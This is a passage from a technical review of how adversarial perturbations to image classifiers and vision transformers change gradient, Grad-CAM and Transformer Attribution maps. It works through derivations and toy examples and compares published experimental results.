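An attacker who moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w^{\top}d$ equal to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that data preparation and training keep the Euclidean lengths of $x$ and $w$ roughly fixed as the number of inputs grows. If $w$ has length 1 and its $n$ weights are equal in size, their absolute values add up to $\sqrt{n}$. This sum is 10 for 100 inputs and 388 for a full image, so the same $\epsilon$ per colour value changes $w^{\top}d$ about 39 times as much for the full image.

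However, the relative change in this model is the same for every input, so the whole map becomes stronger or weaker while its proportions stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total before comparing maps, so the map in their simplest model doesn't move. For the bright spots to move, the network needs at least two hidden units with weights in different directions.

They analyse such a network in an appendix. With hidden units $g(w_j \cdot x)$ and output weights $v_j$, the gradient changes by about

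$$\sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j\cdot x)\,(w_j \cdot d)\, w_j$$

Each unit's contribution to the map now changes by its own factor, so their proportions can shift. If the units' weight vectors are orthogonal, the direction that changes the map most lies along the weight vector of a single unit. The direction that changes the logit fastest usually combines the weight vectors of all the units. An attacker who targets only the label will therefore tend to miss the direction that changes the map most, though the map may still change by a smaller amount.

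Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR10 images and describe the directions as orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

Their main experiment used attacks that change the map but not the label. On 512 ImageNet photographs and a small convolutional network called SqueezeNet, they tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each activation with its value on a reference image. With changes limited to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, even random changes left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels the same, and the deliberate attacks did far more damage. But the random changes mostly disturbed small patches and left the general shape of the maps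 intact. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues think the maps differ because the network itself behaves differently at the original and attacked images. They do not conclude that the methods are broken, since a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at a single image both before and after the attack.

### Jumps in ReLU networks

Many convolutional networks use ReLU between their layers. For a given image, each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the logit is a linear function of the image, so its gradient is constant and its Hessian is zero. When a unit switches, a different linear function applies and the gradient can jump.

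A small perturbation can change a gradient-based map abruptly. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has gradient (1, 0) at (0.51, 0.50) and (0, 1) at (0.50, 0.51). The map moves entirely from the first value to the second, although each value changes by only 0.01, about a third of a budget of 8/255, and the output stays at 0.51.

A zero Hessian therefore doesn't make a gradient map stable, but it does hinder attackers who target the map. They need the map's gradient, which is a second derivative of the logit, and a zero gradient gives them no direction to follow. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the derivative of ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the attack. The paper describes the Hessian of the class probability as zero, but this holds only for the logit. *Improving Adversarial Robustness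 of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) notes that log-probabilities have nonzero second derivatives even in a ReLU network, because the softmax adds curvature. Ordinary PGD needs only first derivatives, so it works on ReLU networks without smoothing, and it may cross many region boundaries before the label changes.

### The geometry of constant output

The images that give a class the same score form a surface in the space of all images, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) relates the change in a gradient map to the shape of this surface. The gradient is always perpendicular to the surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the score stays constant.

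On a circular contour with a radius of 10, a step of 0.1 along the circle turns the gradient by about 0.6 degrees. If the radius is 0.1, the same step turns it by 57 degrees. The contours of a ReLU network are flat pieces that meet at corners, where the curvature is infinite. The contour of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has such a corner, and the two points above lie on either side of it.

To get a finite limit, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, the smooth function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$. A large $\beta$ makes it almost identical to ReLU, and a small $\beta$ rounds off the corner. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at image $p$, scaled to length 1. For two images $p$ and $q$ on the same surface, their theorem states that

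$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,\ell(p,q) \le \beta C\,\ell(p,q)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, $\ell(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest route between the images along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof first limits the size of the Hessian, then divides by the length of the gradient to obtain a limit on the curvature, and finally adds up the turns along the route. It therefore requires that the gradient never become shorter than some fixed length. It also requires that the part of the surface near $p$ be in one piece.

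The theorem assumes a constant score, which suits an attack that keeps the label but not ordinary PGD, since PGD lowers the true class's logit on purpose. A similar calculation works for a straight path that leaves the surface. The direction of the gradient then changes by at most the distance travelled times the largest value along the path of

$$\frac{\|H\|}{\|\nabla y\|}$$

where $\|H\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$ in absolute size. The same curvature thus limits the damage from both kinds of attack.

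These are upper limits, so a high limit doesn't show that a map moves far. The constant $C$ contains products of the sizes of all the layers' weights, and these products can become very large in a deep network. Ghorbani and colleagues derived a similar product and wrote that such bounds are "rarely tight".

Dombrowski and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on VGG-16. They altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that each one's map resembled that of a different photograph. Their loss combined the distance to the desired map with the change in the network's output. They used a softplus network to find the alterations, then tested the images on the original ReLU network. No labels changed for any of the six explanation methods, which included plain gradients and LRP, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

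The theorem also suggests a remedy called β-smoothing. The ReLU network still makes the prediction, but a copy with softplus in place of ReLU and a $\beta$ of about one produces the map. β-smoothing restored the original maps of manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. It also worked for LRP, although the theorem covers only gradient maps. However, a smoothed map explains the softplus copy, which may respond to the image differently from the ReLU network.

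### Grad-CAM after global average pooling

For some networks, the effect of an attack on Grad-CAM follows almost directly from the logits. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), the paper that introduced class activation mapping (CAM), used networks that average each of the last feature maps over all positions and pass the averages to a single linear layer. The averaging step is called global average pooling, and the widely used ResNet networks also end this way. If $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b^c$ is a constant called the bias, the logit is

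$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The derivative of $y^c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position and for every image. Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients therefore changes nothing, and each feature map's weight is a constant. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove in this way that CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same picture for these networks. Multiplying the Grad-CAM map by $Z$ and leaving out the final ReLU gives

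$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}, \qquad y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}$$

The second equation comes from swapping the order of the two sums, as Selvaraju and colleagues do. The logit is a constant plus the average of the class's map.

Since the weights are fixed, this map changes only when the feature maps do. Feature maps in a ReLU network change continuously with the image, so $M^c$ does too, whereas the plain gradient map of the same network can change abruptly. The instability that Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to the network thus depends partly on the explanation method. Sarpong and Commey similarly trace many failures of explanation maps, including manipulation, to the mathematical choices behind each method.

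An attack that lowers the true class's logit must lower that class's map on average, but it doesn't have to move the map's highest point. For example, in a two-class model with zero biases and a 2 by 2 grid in the last layer, an attack could lower the true class's map by 1.5 everywhere and raise the wrong class's map by the same amount, leaving each map's highest point where it was.

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean (logit) |
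|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class, clean | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| True class, attacked | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong class, clean | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong class, attacked | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The attack changes the predicted label, but the true class's map still peaks in the top left corner and the wrong class's map still peaks in the bottom right. After ReLU and rescaling to the range 0 to 1, the true class's map is (1, 0.25, 0, 0) before the attack and (1, 0, 0, 0) after it, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. The wrong class's map after the attack is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1), and its cosine similarity with the true class's clean map is 0.10. Grad-CAM would therefore appear robust in a study that compares maps for a fixed class, but fragile in one that compares maps for whichever class the model predicts.

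The same logits can also result from a different change to the true class's map. If the attack takes the whole reduction from the top left corner, the map becomes (−2, 1, 0, −1). Its mean is again −0.5, but its peak is now in the top right corner. PGD's loss is the same in both cases because lowering any position by one unit lowers the logit by $1/Z$. The earlier layers determine which positions are easiest to change, and this cannot be determined from the logits. If every value fell by 4 or more, none would remain positive, and ReLU would leave the map blank.

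### Where the Grad-CAM identity fails

The boxer map that survived the "airliner" attack resembles the uniform fall in the table, but VGG-16 flattens its last feature maps into one list instead of applying global average pooling. Its fully connected layers can then give each position its own weight.

Draelos and Carin analyse the simplest network of this kind, with a single fully connected layer. Suppose it has one feature map with two positions, whose values are (2, 1) and weights are (3, −1). The logit is 6 − 1 = 5. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and returns the map (2, 1), which assigns positive relevance to the second position, even though that position lowers the logit. If an attack changes the values to (1, 2), the logit falls to 1, but the Grad-CAM map still sums to 3. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each value by its own gradient. It gives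 (6, −1) before the attack and (3, −2) after it, which sum to the logits, 5 and 1.

VGG-16 has several fully connected layers with ReLU between them, so its gradients at the last convolutional layer depend on which units are active. An attack can therefore change Grad-CAM's weights as well as the feature maps. The same is true of Grad-CAM at an earlier convolutional layer of any ReLU network.

The identity also fails if the software takes gradients of probabilities. For a network with global average pooling, the weight of feature map $k$ is then

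$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{p_c}{Z}\Big(w_k^c - \sum_m p_m w_k^m\Big)$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of class $m$. These weights change with the probabilities even though the linear layer is fixed. With only two classes, the map is proportional to the difference between the two class maps. In the table this difference is (5, 1, 0, −2) before the attack and (2, −2, −3, −5) after it. With more classes, an attack also changes which rivals count most in the comparison. Mehrpanah and colleagues use log-probabilities for all their gradient maps, including Grad-CAM, so the logit identity doesn't describe their results either.

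### An attack's route through Transformer Attribution

In a transformer, an attack can affect the map at more points. Each attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides the results by a constant, and applies softmax to get the attention weights. It then uses these weights to average the values. When PGD alters the image, it alters the tokens and therefore the queries, keys and values.

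The gradient of the class score with respect to an attention weight measures how much the score would rise if one token attended more to another. It equals the dot product of the attended token's value vector and the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output. An attack can change this product by altering the value vector or by altering how later layers respond to the head's output.

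The following example illustrates the possible effect on Chefer, Gur and Wolf's simpler method, which multiplies gradients by attention weights. Suppose an image has two patches and the transformer has one block with one head. The table gives the class token's row, except for the 0.20 of its attention that goes to itself.

| | Patch one | Patch two |
|---|---|---|
| Clean attention | 0.50 | 0.30 |
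| Clean gradient | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Clean score after the cut | 0.20 | 0 |
| Attacked attention | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Attacked gradient | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Attacked score after the cut | 0 | 0.105 |

Only patch one has a nonzero score in the clean map, and only patch two does in the attacked map. The attention weights have moved by 0.05 and are still higher for patch one, so the attention rollout map would hardly change. The switch comes from the signs of the gradients. The scores for patches one and two would have been 0.18 and 0 if only the attention had changed, and 0 and 0.09 if only the gradients had changed.

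Setting negative products to zero makes the switch look complete because it removes the weaker patch from each map. After rescaling, the maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which don't overlap. The step doesn't enlarge the change in any single entry, and here it reduces the change for patch one from 0.245 to 0.20. With several heads, it also comes before the averaging, so negative products in one head can't cancel positive ones in another.

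In full TA, where relevance replaces the attention weight, a change of sign in either the relevance or the gradient can remove an entry.

The rescaling that Chefer and colleagues apply at skip connections can make relevance shares jump. Their formula multiplies each branch's shares by the sign of the branch's total and then adjusts their size. Suppose one unit of relevance arrives, a branch with two entries receives raw shares of 1.00 and −0.99, and the other branch receives 0.99 in total. The first branch's total is 0.01, and the rescaling leaves its shares unchanged. If an attack changes the raw shares to 0.99 and −1.00, the first branch's total becomes −0.01 and the other's becomes 1.01. The rescaled shares are then about −0.97 and 0.98, so both have changed sign although the raw shares moved by only 0.01 each. This can happen only when a branch's total is close to zero, and the simpler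 method avoids it because it doesn't use relevance.

Finally, TA multiplies the results across blocks. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the tables of positive scores for two blocks, with $E_1$ nearer the output, the product is

$$(I+E_1)(I+E_2) = I + E_1 + E_2 + E_1E_2$$

A change in $E_1$ affects the map directly and through the last term. If the class token's row in $E_1$ switches from patch one to patch two, the last term uses patch two's row of $E_2$ instead of patch one's, and the map credits the patches from which patch two drew its information. A change in the class token's row of $E_2$ reaches the map in full, while a change in any other row is weighted by the class token's score for that patch in $E_1$. The identity matrix preserves a direct path past each block, so a disturbed block adds to the other blocks' contributions without erasing them.

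### How sensitive softmax is

The attention weights themselves respond to the attack through softmax. Let $s_j$ be the score that a head gives to token $j$ before softmax, and $a_j$ the resulting weight. Differentiating $a_j = e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$ gives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = -a_j a_k \quad (k \ne j)$$

The first expression is largest at $a_j = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at $a_j = 0.99$. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16, each weight and the expression are both about 0.005. Small changes in the scores therefore have little absolute effect on very peaked or very even attention, and the most effect when a few tokens share the attention. In the two-patch example, changes of about −0.11 and +0.15 in the patches' scores are enough to produce the new weights.

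However, both extremes have weaknesses. When attention is even, raising one token's score by 0.1 increases its weight by about 10%. The absolute change is tiny, but if the weights were nearly equal, that token now has the highest one, and rescaling can make it the brightest spot on the map.

Small changes to the scores barely affect peaked attention, but large ones can shift it substantially. If a token has a weight of 0.99, lowering its score by 0.1 reduces the weight to about 0.989, while lowering the score by 5 reduces the weight to 0.40. If the attention moves completely from one token to another, the two weights change by 1 each, far more than any small disturbance would change a row of equal weights. This is consistent with Mehrpanah and colleagues' finding that the worst-case change is greater for layers whose attention can become more concentrated.

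These derivations do not determine how large the shifts are in a trained network under PGD. For the gradient map, the size depends on the curvature along the attack's path, which may be far from the worst case. For Grad-CAM after global average pooling, it depends on how the change in the logit is distributed over the grid, and the peak can stay in place or move for the same logits. For TA, it depends on how many important gradients and relevance scores are close enough to zero to change sign, and on whether the other heads and blocks outweigh the ones where signs change.

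## Experiments with Grad-CAM on convolutional networks

In the airliner test on VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for the fixed classes "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals. They show this result in one picture and do not name the attack or report a perturbation budget or a score.

The published probabilities show that the attack changed the animals' logits. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. On the clean image, "boxer" had a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" 0.1, so the "boxer" logit was about 1.4 higher than the "tiger cat" logit. On the attacked image, the probabilities were $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, so the "boxer" logit was about 8.7 lower. At least one of the two logits must therefore have moved by about 5 or more, yet both maps still highlighted the right animal.

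The "airliner" logit ended about 46 above the "boxer" logit. We can't tell from the probabilities how much of this gap came from raising "airliner" and how much from lowering "boxer". If most of it came from raising "airliner", most of the evidence for the boxer may have remained. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) proposes maps that use the differences between logits, because these differences determine the label.

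Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for both the correct class and the predicted class when VGG-16 misclassified images that had not been attacked. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, did the same for attacked images, using CAM. In their main example, an attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change switched the classification from "badger" to "computer". They drew the maps for both classes before and after the attack, all on one colour scale. The attack weakened the brightest region of the "badger" map and strengthened that of the "computer" map. Scaling each map separately from 0 to 1 would have hidden the weakening, and the "badger" map might have looked as steady as the "boxer" map did.

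Xu and colleagues also removed the perturbation from one small square of the image at a time and measured the effect on the logits of the true and target classes. In the badger example, the perturbation in most squares did more to raise the "computer" logit than to lower the "badger" logit. The map for the true class has a good chance of remaining largely intact under this kind of attack.

### Five face-recognition networks

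Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, reported a consistent shift in the highlighted region across five networks. They trained the networks to recognise 50 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. They then computed one-step FGSM attacks on ResNet50 and gave the same altered photographs to all five networks. Their measure of change is an inverted structural similarity,

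$$\frac{1 - \mathrm{SSIM}}{2}$$

averaged over the test photographs. It is 0 for identical maps and 0.5 for maps with an SSIM of zero. The table gives their results for the smallest and largest budgets, with the accuracies they measured on photographs without preprocessing.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, budget 0.01 | Accuracy, budget 0.1 | Map change, budget 0.01 | Map change, budget 0.1 |
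|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% | 0.128 | 0.292 |
| ResNet101 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| InceptionV3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% | 0.161 | 0.296 |
| Xception | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% | 0.162 | 0.280 |

If the colour values run from 0 to 1, the larger budget is about 26/255, about three times the common 8/255. At that budget, VGG16 had the steadiest maps and the smallest loss of accuracy, and InceptionV3 was worst on both counts. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that networks fail because the region they rely on shifts.

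With an attack budget of 0.01, no network lost more than half a percentage point of accuracy, and two became slightly more accurate. But the maps changed 32% to 78% as much as they did with ten times the budget. Few labels can have changed, so a switch of class explains little of the change in the maps. Random noise of the same size might have changed the maps as much, but Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't state which class they computed the maps for.

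Networks whose maps changed more did not always lose more accuracy. ResNet50's maps changed slightly more than Xception's at the largest perturbation budget, yet ResNet50 lost 20 points of accuracy and Xception lost 36.

### PGD on small images

In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) used PGD to attack a ResNet that classifies the small images of CIFAR-10. They drew Grad-CAM maps of the last convolutional layer for the predicted class, the true class and the wrong class that the attack produced, and judged the maps by eye. They ran PGD from a standard software library but don't report the perturbation budget or the number of steps.

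The predicted-class map stayed in the same region after the attack. The true-class map changed substantially, which is the loss of attention the title refers to. The wrong-class map came to resemble the true-class map from before the attack. In the airliner test, however, the true-class maps persisted.

Part of this difference may come from the formula. Kotyan and Vargas define the network's output as a list of probabilities and take gradients of that output, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues use logits. Suppose that a network ends in global average pooling and that only two classes, $a$ and $b$, have any appreciable probability. The Grad-CAM weights for probabilities then become

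$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{p_a p_b}{Z}\,(w_k^a - w_k^b) = -\alpha_k^b$$

Before any ReLU, the map for one class is the negative of the map for the other. If the predicted-class map covers the object both before and after the attack, the true-class map must cover it before and lie outside it afterwards, as Kotyan and Vargas describe. Two logit maps can both cover the object, so the network may still have found evidence for the true class in the same place.

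This can't be the whole explanation. Kotyan and Vargas also tried an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. Under this attack, the wrong-class map moved towards or away from those pixels, while the true-class map hardly changed. If the two maps were exact negatives, both would have changed, so either other classes must have had substantial probabilities or the software must not have followed the written formula. Either way, the same network and map method produced different patterns under different attacks.

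### Measurements on ImageNet

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, tested Grad-CAM on a much larger scale. They altered each of the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that InceptionV3 classified correctly, using a single gradient step towards the label the network considered least likely. They kept the same number of top-scoring cells from the 8 by 8 Grad-CAM grids before and after the attack and computed the IoU of the two sets.

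| Cells kept | IoU, label changed | IoU, label unchanged | IoU, random cells (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.31 |

The last column is the overlap expected if both sets of cells were random. An IoU of 0.393 means that roughly three of the five brightest cells stayed the same. Even failed attacks replaced one or two of the five. The maps moved further when the label changed, but some of that difference may come from the images themselves. Even before the attack, the maps for images whose labels later changed overlapped less with the box around the object (0.647 against 0.701).

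Repeating the step changed the maps more. For images whose label changed, the IoU fell from 0.451 after one round to 0.277 after two and 0.209 after three. The share of successful attacks rose only from 96.8% to 98.1% between the second and third rounds, so the maps kept changing after nearly all the labels had changed. Wu and colleagues don't give the perturbation budget for this analysis. Their defence experiments use steps of 0.15, almost five times 8/255, and after three rounds the altered images were visibly different from the originals.

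Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) come closer to a normal PGD test in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with PGD at a budget of 4/255, which changed the label in 99.97% of cases. They then compared the clean and attacked Grad-CAM maps by squared error and SSIM, but showed the scores only in plots. They report that the highlighted region usually moves only a little, though the size of the shift varies widely between images.

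Lorenz and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It succeeded on every image, yet many of its maps were very similar to the clean ones, so the label can change while the map stays much the same. DeepFool is designed to stop close to the point where the label changes, while PGD keeps increasing the loss for as many steps as the attacker allows. Those extra steps could cause much of the change in the maps under PGD, as they seem to in Wu and colleagues' later rounds.

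Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, compared maps with the object's outline rather than with each other. They attacked EfficientNetV2B0, a compact convolutional network, and drew the map for whichever class the network predicted. The overlap between the top 15% of Grad-CAM pixels and the object was 34.7% on clean images, 33.7% after FGSM and 32.8% after ten steps of BIM, a close relative of PGD. This drop was small, though larger than for the two other methods they tried.

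BIM reduced accuracy by 44 percentage points, so if the newly misclassified images accounted for the whole fall in overlap, their overlap fell by only about 4 points on average. The measure's maximum possible score is also low. If an object fills 40% of the picture, even a map whose top 15% lies entirely on the object scores only 37.5%.

### Do the results conflict?

The designs differ in almost every respect.

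| Study | Network and images | Attack and budget | Number of images | Class of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | VGG-16, ImageNet classes | not given | one shown | true |
| Wu and colleagues | InceptionV3, ImageNet | one to three steps towards the least likely label, budget not given | 38,245 | true in the examples, not given for the scores |
| Kotyan and Vargas | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD, budget not given | not given | true, wrong and predicted |
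| Chakraborty and colleagues | five networks, faces | FGSM, 0.01 to 0.1 | probably 296, judging by the accuracies | not given |
| Lorenz and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD, 4/255 | not given | not given |
| Nur and Sadat | EfficientNetV2B0, ImageNet | FGSM and BIM, 2.5% (about 6/255) | 189 | predicted |

The missing entries in the last column matter more for Grad-CAM than for most gradient methods. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) compares the maps that seven methods give for different classes of the same image. Most of the methods produced similar maps for every class, but Grad-CAM was the exception.

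The airliner test and Wu and colleagues' scores are compatible for the true class, because a map can highlight an animal without keeping the same brightest cells. If a dog fills 20 of the 64 cells, the five brightest could all change and still be on the dog. Kotyan and Vargas's true-class maps are harder to reconcile with the airliner test, but their use of probabilities could explain some of the difference.

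Kotyan and Vargas's maps and Nur and Sadat's scores both indicate that the map for the predicted class still tends to cover the object when the label is wrong. Such a map is not necessarily faulty. An attack that accepts any wrong label may produce a similar one, such as another kind of bird, and the network may rely on the same part of the picture for both labels. An attack that aims for "airliner" might give a different result.

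None of the six studies reports a comparison with random noise of the same size, so we can't tell from them how much of the map's movement is specific to attacks. The results above also come from attacks that target only the label. An attacker who includes the map in the loss, as Zhang and colleagues did with CAM, has far more control over where the map moves.

### Results from recent papers

*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) compares an attack with random noise, but only on selected images and for a network trained to resist both. The Grad-CAM maps stayed in roughly the same place under attacks with budgets from 0.05 to 0.15, even as accuracy fell. Under Gaussian noise, most maps stayed in place up to a standard deviation of 0.10, but all of them clearly shifted at 0.15 and above. An attack that changes every colour value by its full budget of 0.15 has about the same Euclidean length as noise with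 that standard deviation, so on these images noise moved the maps at least as much as an attack of similar size. An ordinary network could behave differently, but the example shows why a shift under attack means little without a comparison with noise.

Other recent papers study attacks that are more visible or more local than PGD. *STROKE* (2026) covers about 2% of the pixels with small shapes. In its ResNet-50 examples, the Grad-CAM map for the new prediction often moves away from the original object. *IAP* (2025) alters a single patch of the image and checks whether Grad-CAM's highest point falls inside it. On most networks the peak stayed outside the patch in more than 70% of attacked images, but on ResNet-50 in only 53.7%. Neither result is strong evidence about PGD, which spreads its changes over the whole image, but both support Kotyan and Vargas's observation that the type of attack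 affects which region the map highlights.

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) draws Grad-CAM maps for the attacker's target label, even when the attack fails. In those failed cases, the maps still highlight regions that support the label, but too weakly to make it the top prediction. The researchers use the maps only to locate evidence and warn that they don't establish a causal contribution. The same caution applies to Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that shifting regions make networks fail, and to Wu and colleagues' suggestion that attacks succeed by scattering the network's attention.

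In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) correlated the maps of networks trained in four ways, two standard (Adam and SGD) and two adversarial (with FGSM or PGD). They computed every map on unaltered images from three datasets of ten classes each, so the study measures how training changes the map of the same clean image, not how a PGD attack changes a map.

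Across six explanation methods, maps from the two adversarially trained networks were more alike than maps from the two standard ones. Maps from an adversarially trained network and a standard one had little in common. The two standard networks' maps often ranked the pixels differently, even though the networks had nearly equal accuracy on one dataset (81.8% and 82.6%). An attack result from one trained network may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture.

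Grad-CAM was an exception in two of their tests. Adversarial training made the maps from different architectures consistently more alike for every method except Grad-CAM, which they computed at an intermediate layer rather than at the input. They also outlined the objects in 1,200 images by hand and divided the average score inside the outline by the average score outside. For networks trained with PGD, this ratio rose significantly with the network's confidence for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, but not for Grad-CAM.

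## Experiments with PGD on vision transformers

Grad-CAM and TA can be compared directly on a vision transformer, because both give each image patch one score. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, compared them and three other methods on images altered with PGD. They also proposed a defence, denoised diffusion smoothing (DDS), which adds noise to an image and then removes it before the transformer receives the image. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated much of this work and added runs without an attack. The replication is the better guide, because the original scores follow patterns that are hard to explain.

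### One attack, five methods

Both teams ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. Kurek and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16 and DeiT-Base, a transformer of similar design that needs less training data. Hu and colleagues also tested Swin, which computes attention within small windows of the image, and used two more image datasets, COCO and Cityscapes. Kurek and colleagues did not have the trained models or a full description of the tests, so they left out both datasets.

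The main test uses the 4,276 outlined photographs, from 445 categories, on which Chefer and colleagues first tested TA. The researchers attack each photograph, compute a map of the attacked version and compare the map with the object's outline. They test Grad-CAM, TA, LRP, attention rollout and raw attention, which is the attention weights of one block. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16 beside two sets of clean scores.

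| Method | Pixel accuracy: Chefer, clean | Kurek, clean | Kurek, PGD | Mean IoU: Chefer, clean | Kurek, clean | Kurek, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Rollout | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| TA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

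The attack lowered TA's pixel accuracy by 0.07 and its mean IoU by 0.10, while both scores rose by about 0.01 for Grad-CAM. TA's lead over Grad-CAM shrank from 0.14 to 0.06 in pixel accuracy and from 0.21 to 0.10 in mean IoU. Average precision fell from 0.86 to 0.82 for TA and stayed at 0.72 for Grad-CAM.

The replication's own clean runs are the better baseline for its attacked runs, because Kurek and colleagues followed Hu and colleagues' code for rollout and LRP, which differs slightly from Chefer and colleagues' code. Measured against the older clean scores, the attack would seem to raise LRP's pixel accuracy by 0.15 and lower rollout's by only 0.02. With the same code in both conditions, LRP hardly changes and rollout loses 0.06. Grad-CAM's apparent gain also shrinks, from 0.03 to 0.01. Kurek and colleagues found no difference between the three teams' Grad-CAM code and suggest that hardware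 may explain the remaining gap between the clean scores.

### Why Grad-CAM's scores held steady

Grad-CAM scored poorly even on clean images, so its scores had little room to fall under PGD. If background made up 66% of the pixels, an empty map would match Grad-CAM's clean pixel accuracy of 0.66 and have a mean IoU of 0.33. Grad-CAM's clean mean IoU of 0.41 is closer to that than to TA's 0.62.

Chefer and colleagues' masking tests on clean images also suggest that LRP and Grad-CAM, the two methods whose scores held steady under PGD, had the least informative maps to begin with. If a map contained no information about the model, hiding the highest-scoring pixels first would reduce accuracy about as much as hiding the lowest-scoring pixels first. For LRP, the areas under the two accuracy curves were almost equal, at 41.9% for highest-first and 43.5% for lowest-first. The gap was slightly larger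 for Grad-CAM, at 34.1% and 41.5%, and much larger for TA, at 17.0% and 54.2%.

The maps could also have changed while their scores stayed steady. Kurek and colleagues compare each map with an outline and never with the map of the clean image, so an attack could replace one poor set of Grad-CAM highlights with another without lowering the score. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) shows Grad-CAM and attention maps for several transformers before and after attacks, including a version of PGD that limits the total change to the image. In its examples, the highlighted areas spread to regions unrelated to the main object.

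### The class behind the maps

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Kurek and colleagues say in their papers which class the maps explain in the outline test. If they used the predicted class, part of TA's loss could come from comparing a map for a wrong label with the true object's outline.

Rollout's map doesn't depend on a class, so a switch of class can't explain why its mean IoU fell by 0.08, nearly as much as TA's. The attack must have changed the attention weights enough to cause this drop by themselves. This is only a partial check on TA, which may have lost accuracy for a different reason, but a switch of class isn't needed to explain TA's drop either.

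Kurek and colleagues also don't report how many labels the attack changed. Hu and colleagues report classification accuracy but don't define how they measured it, so the replication leaves out the accuracy column.

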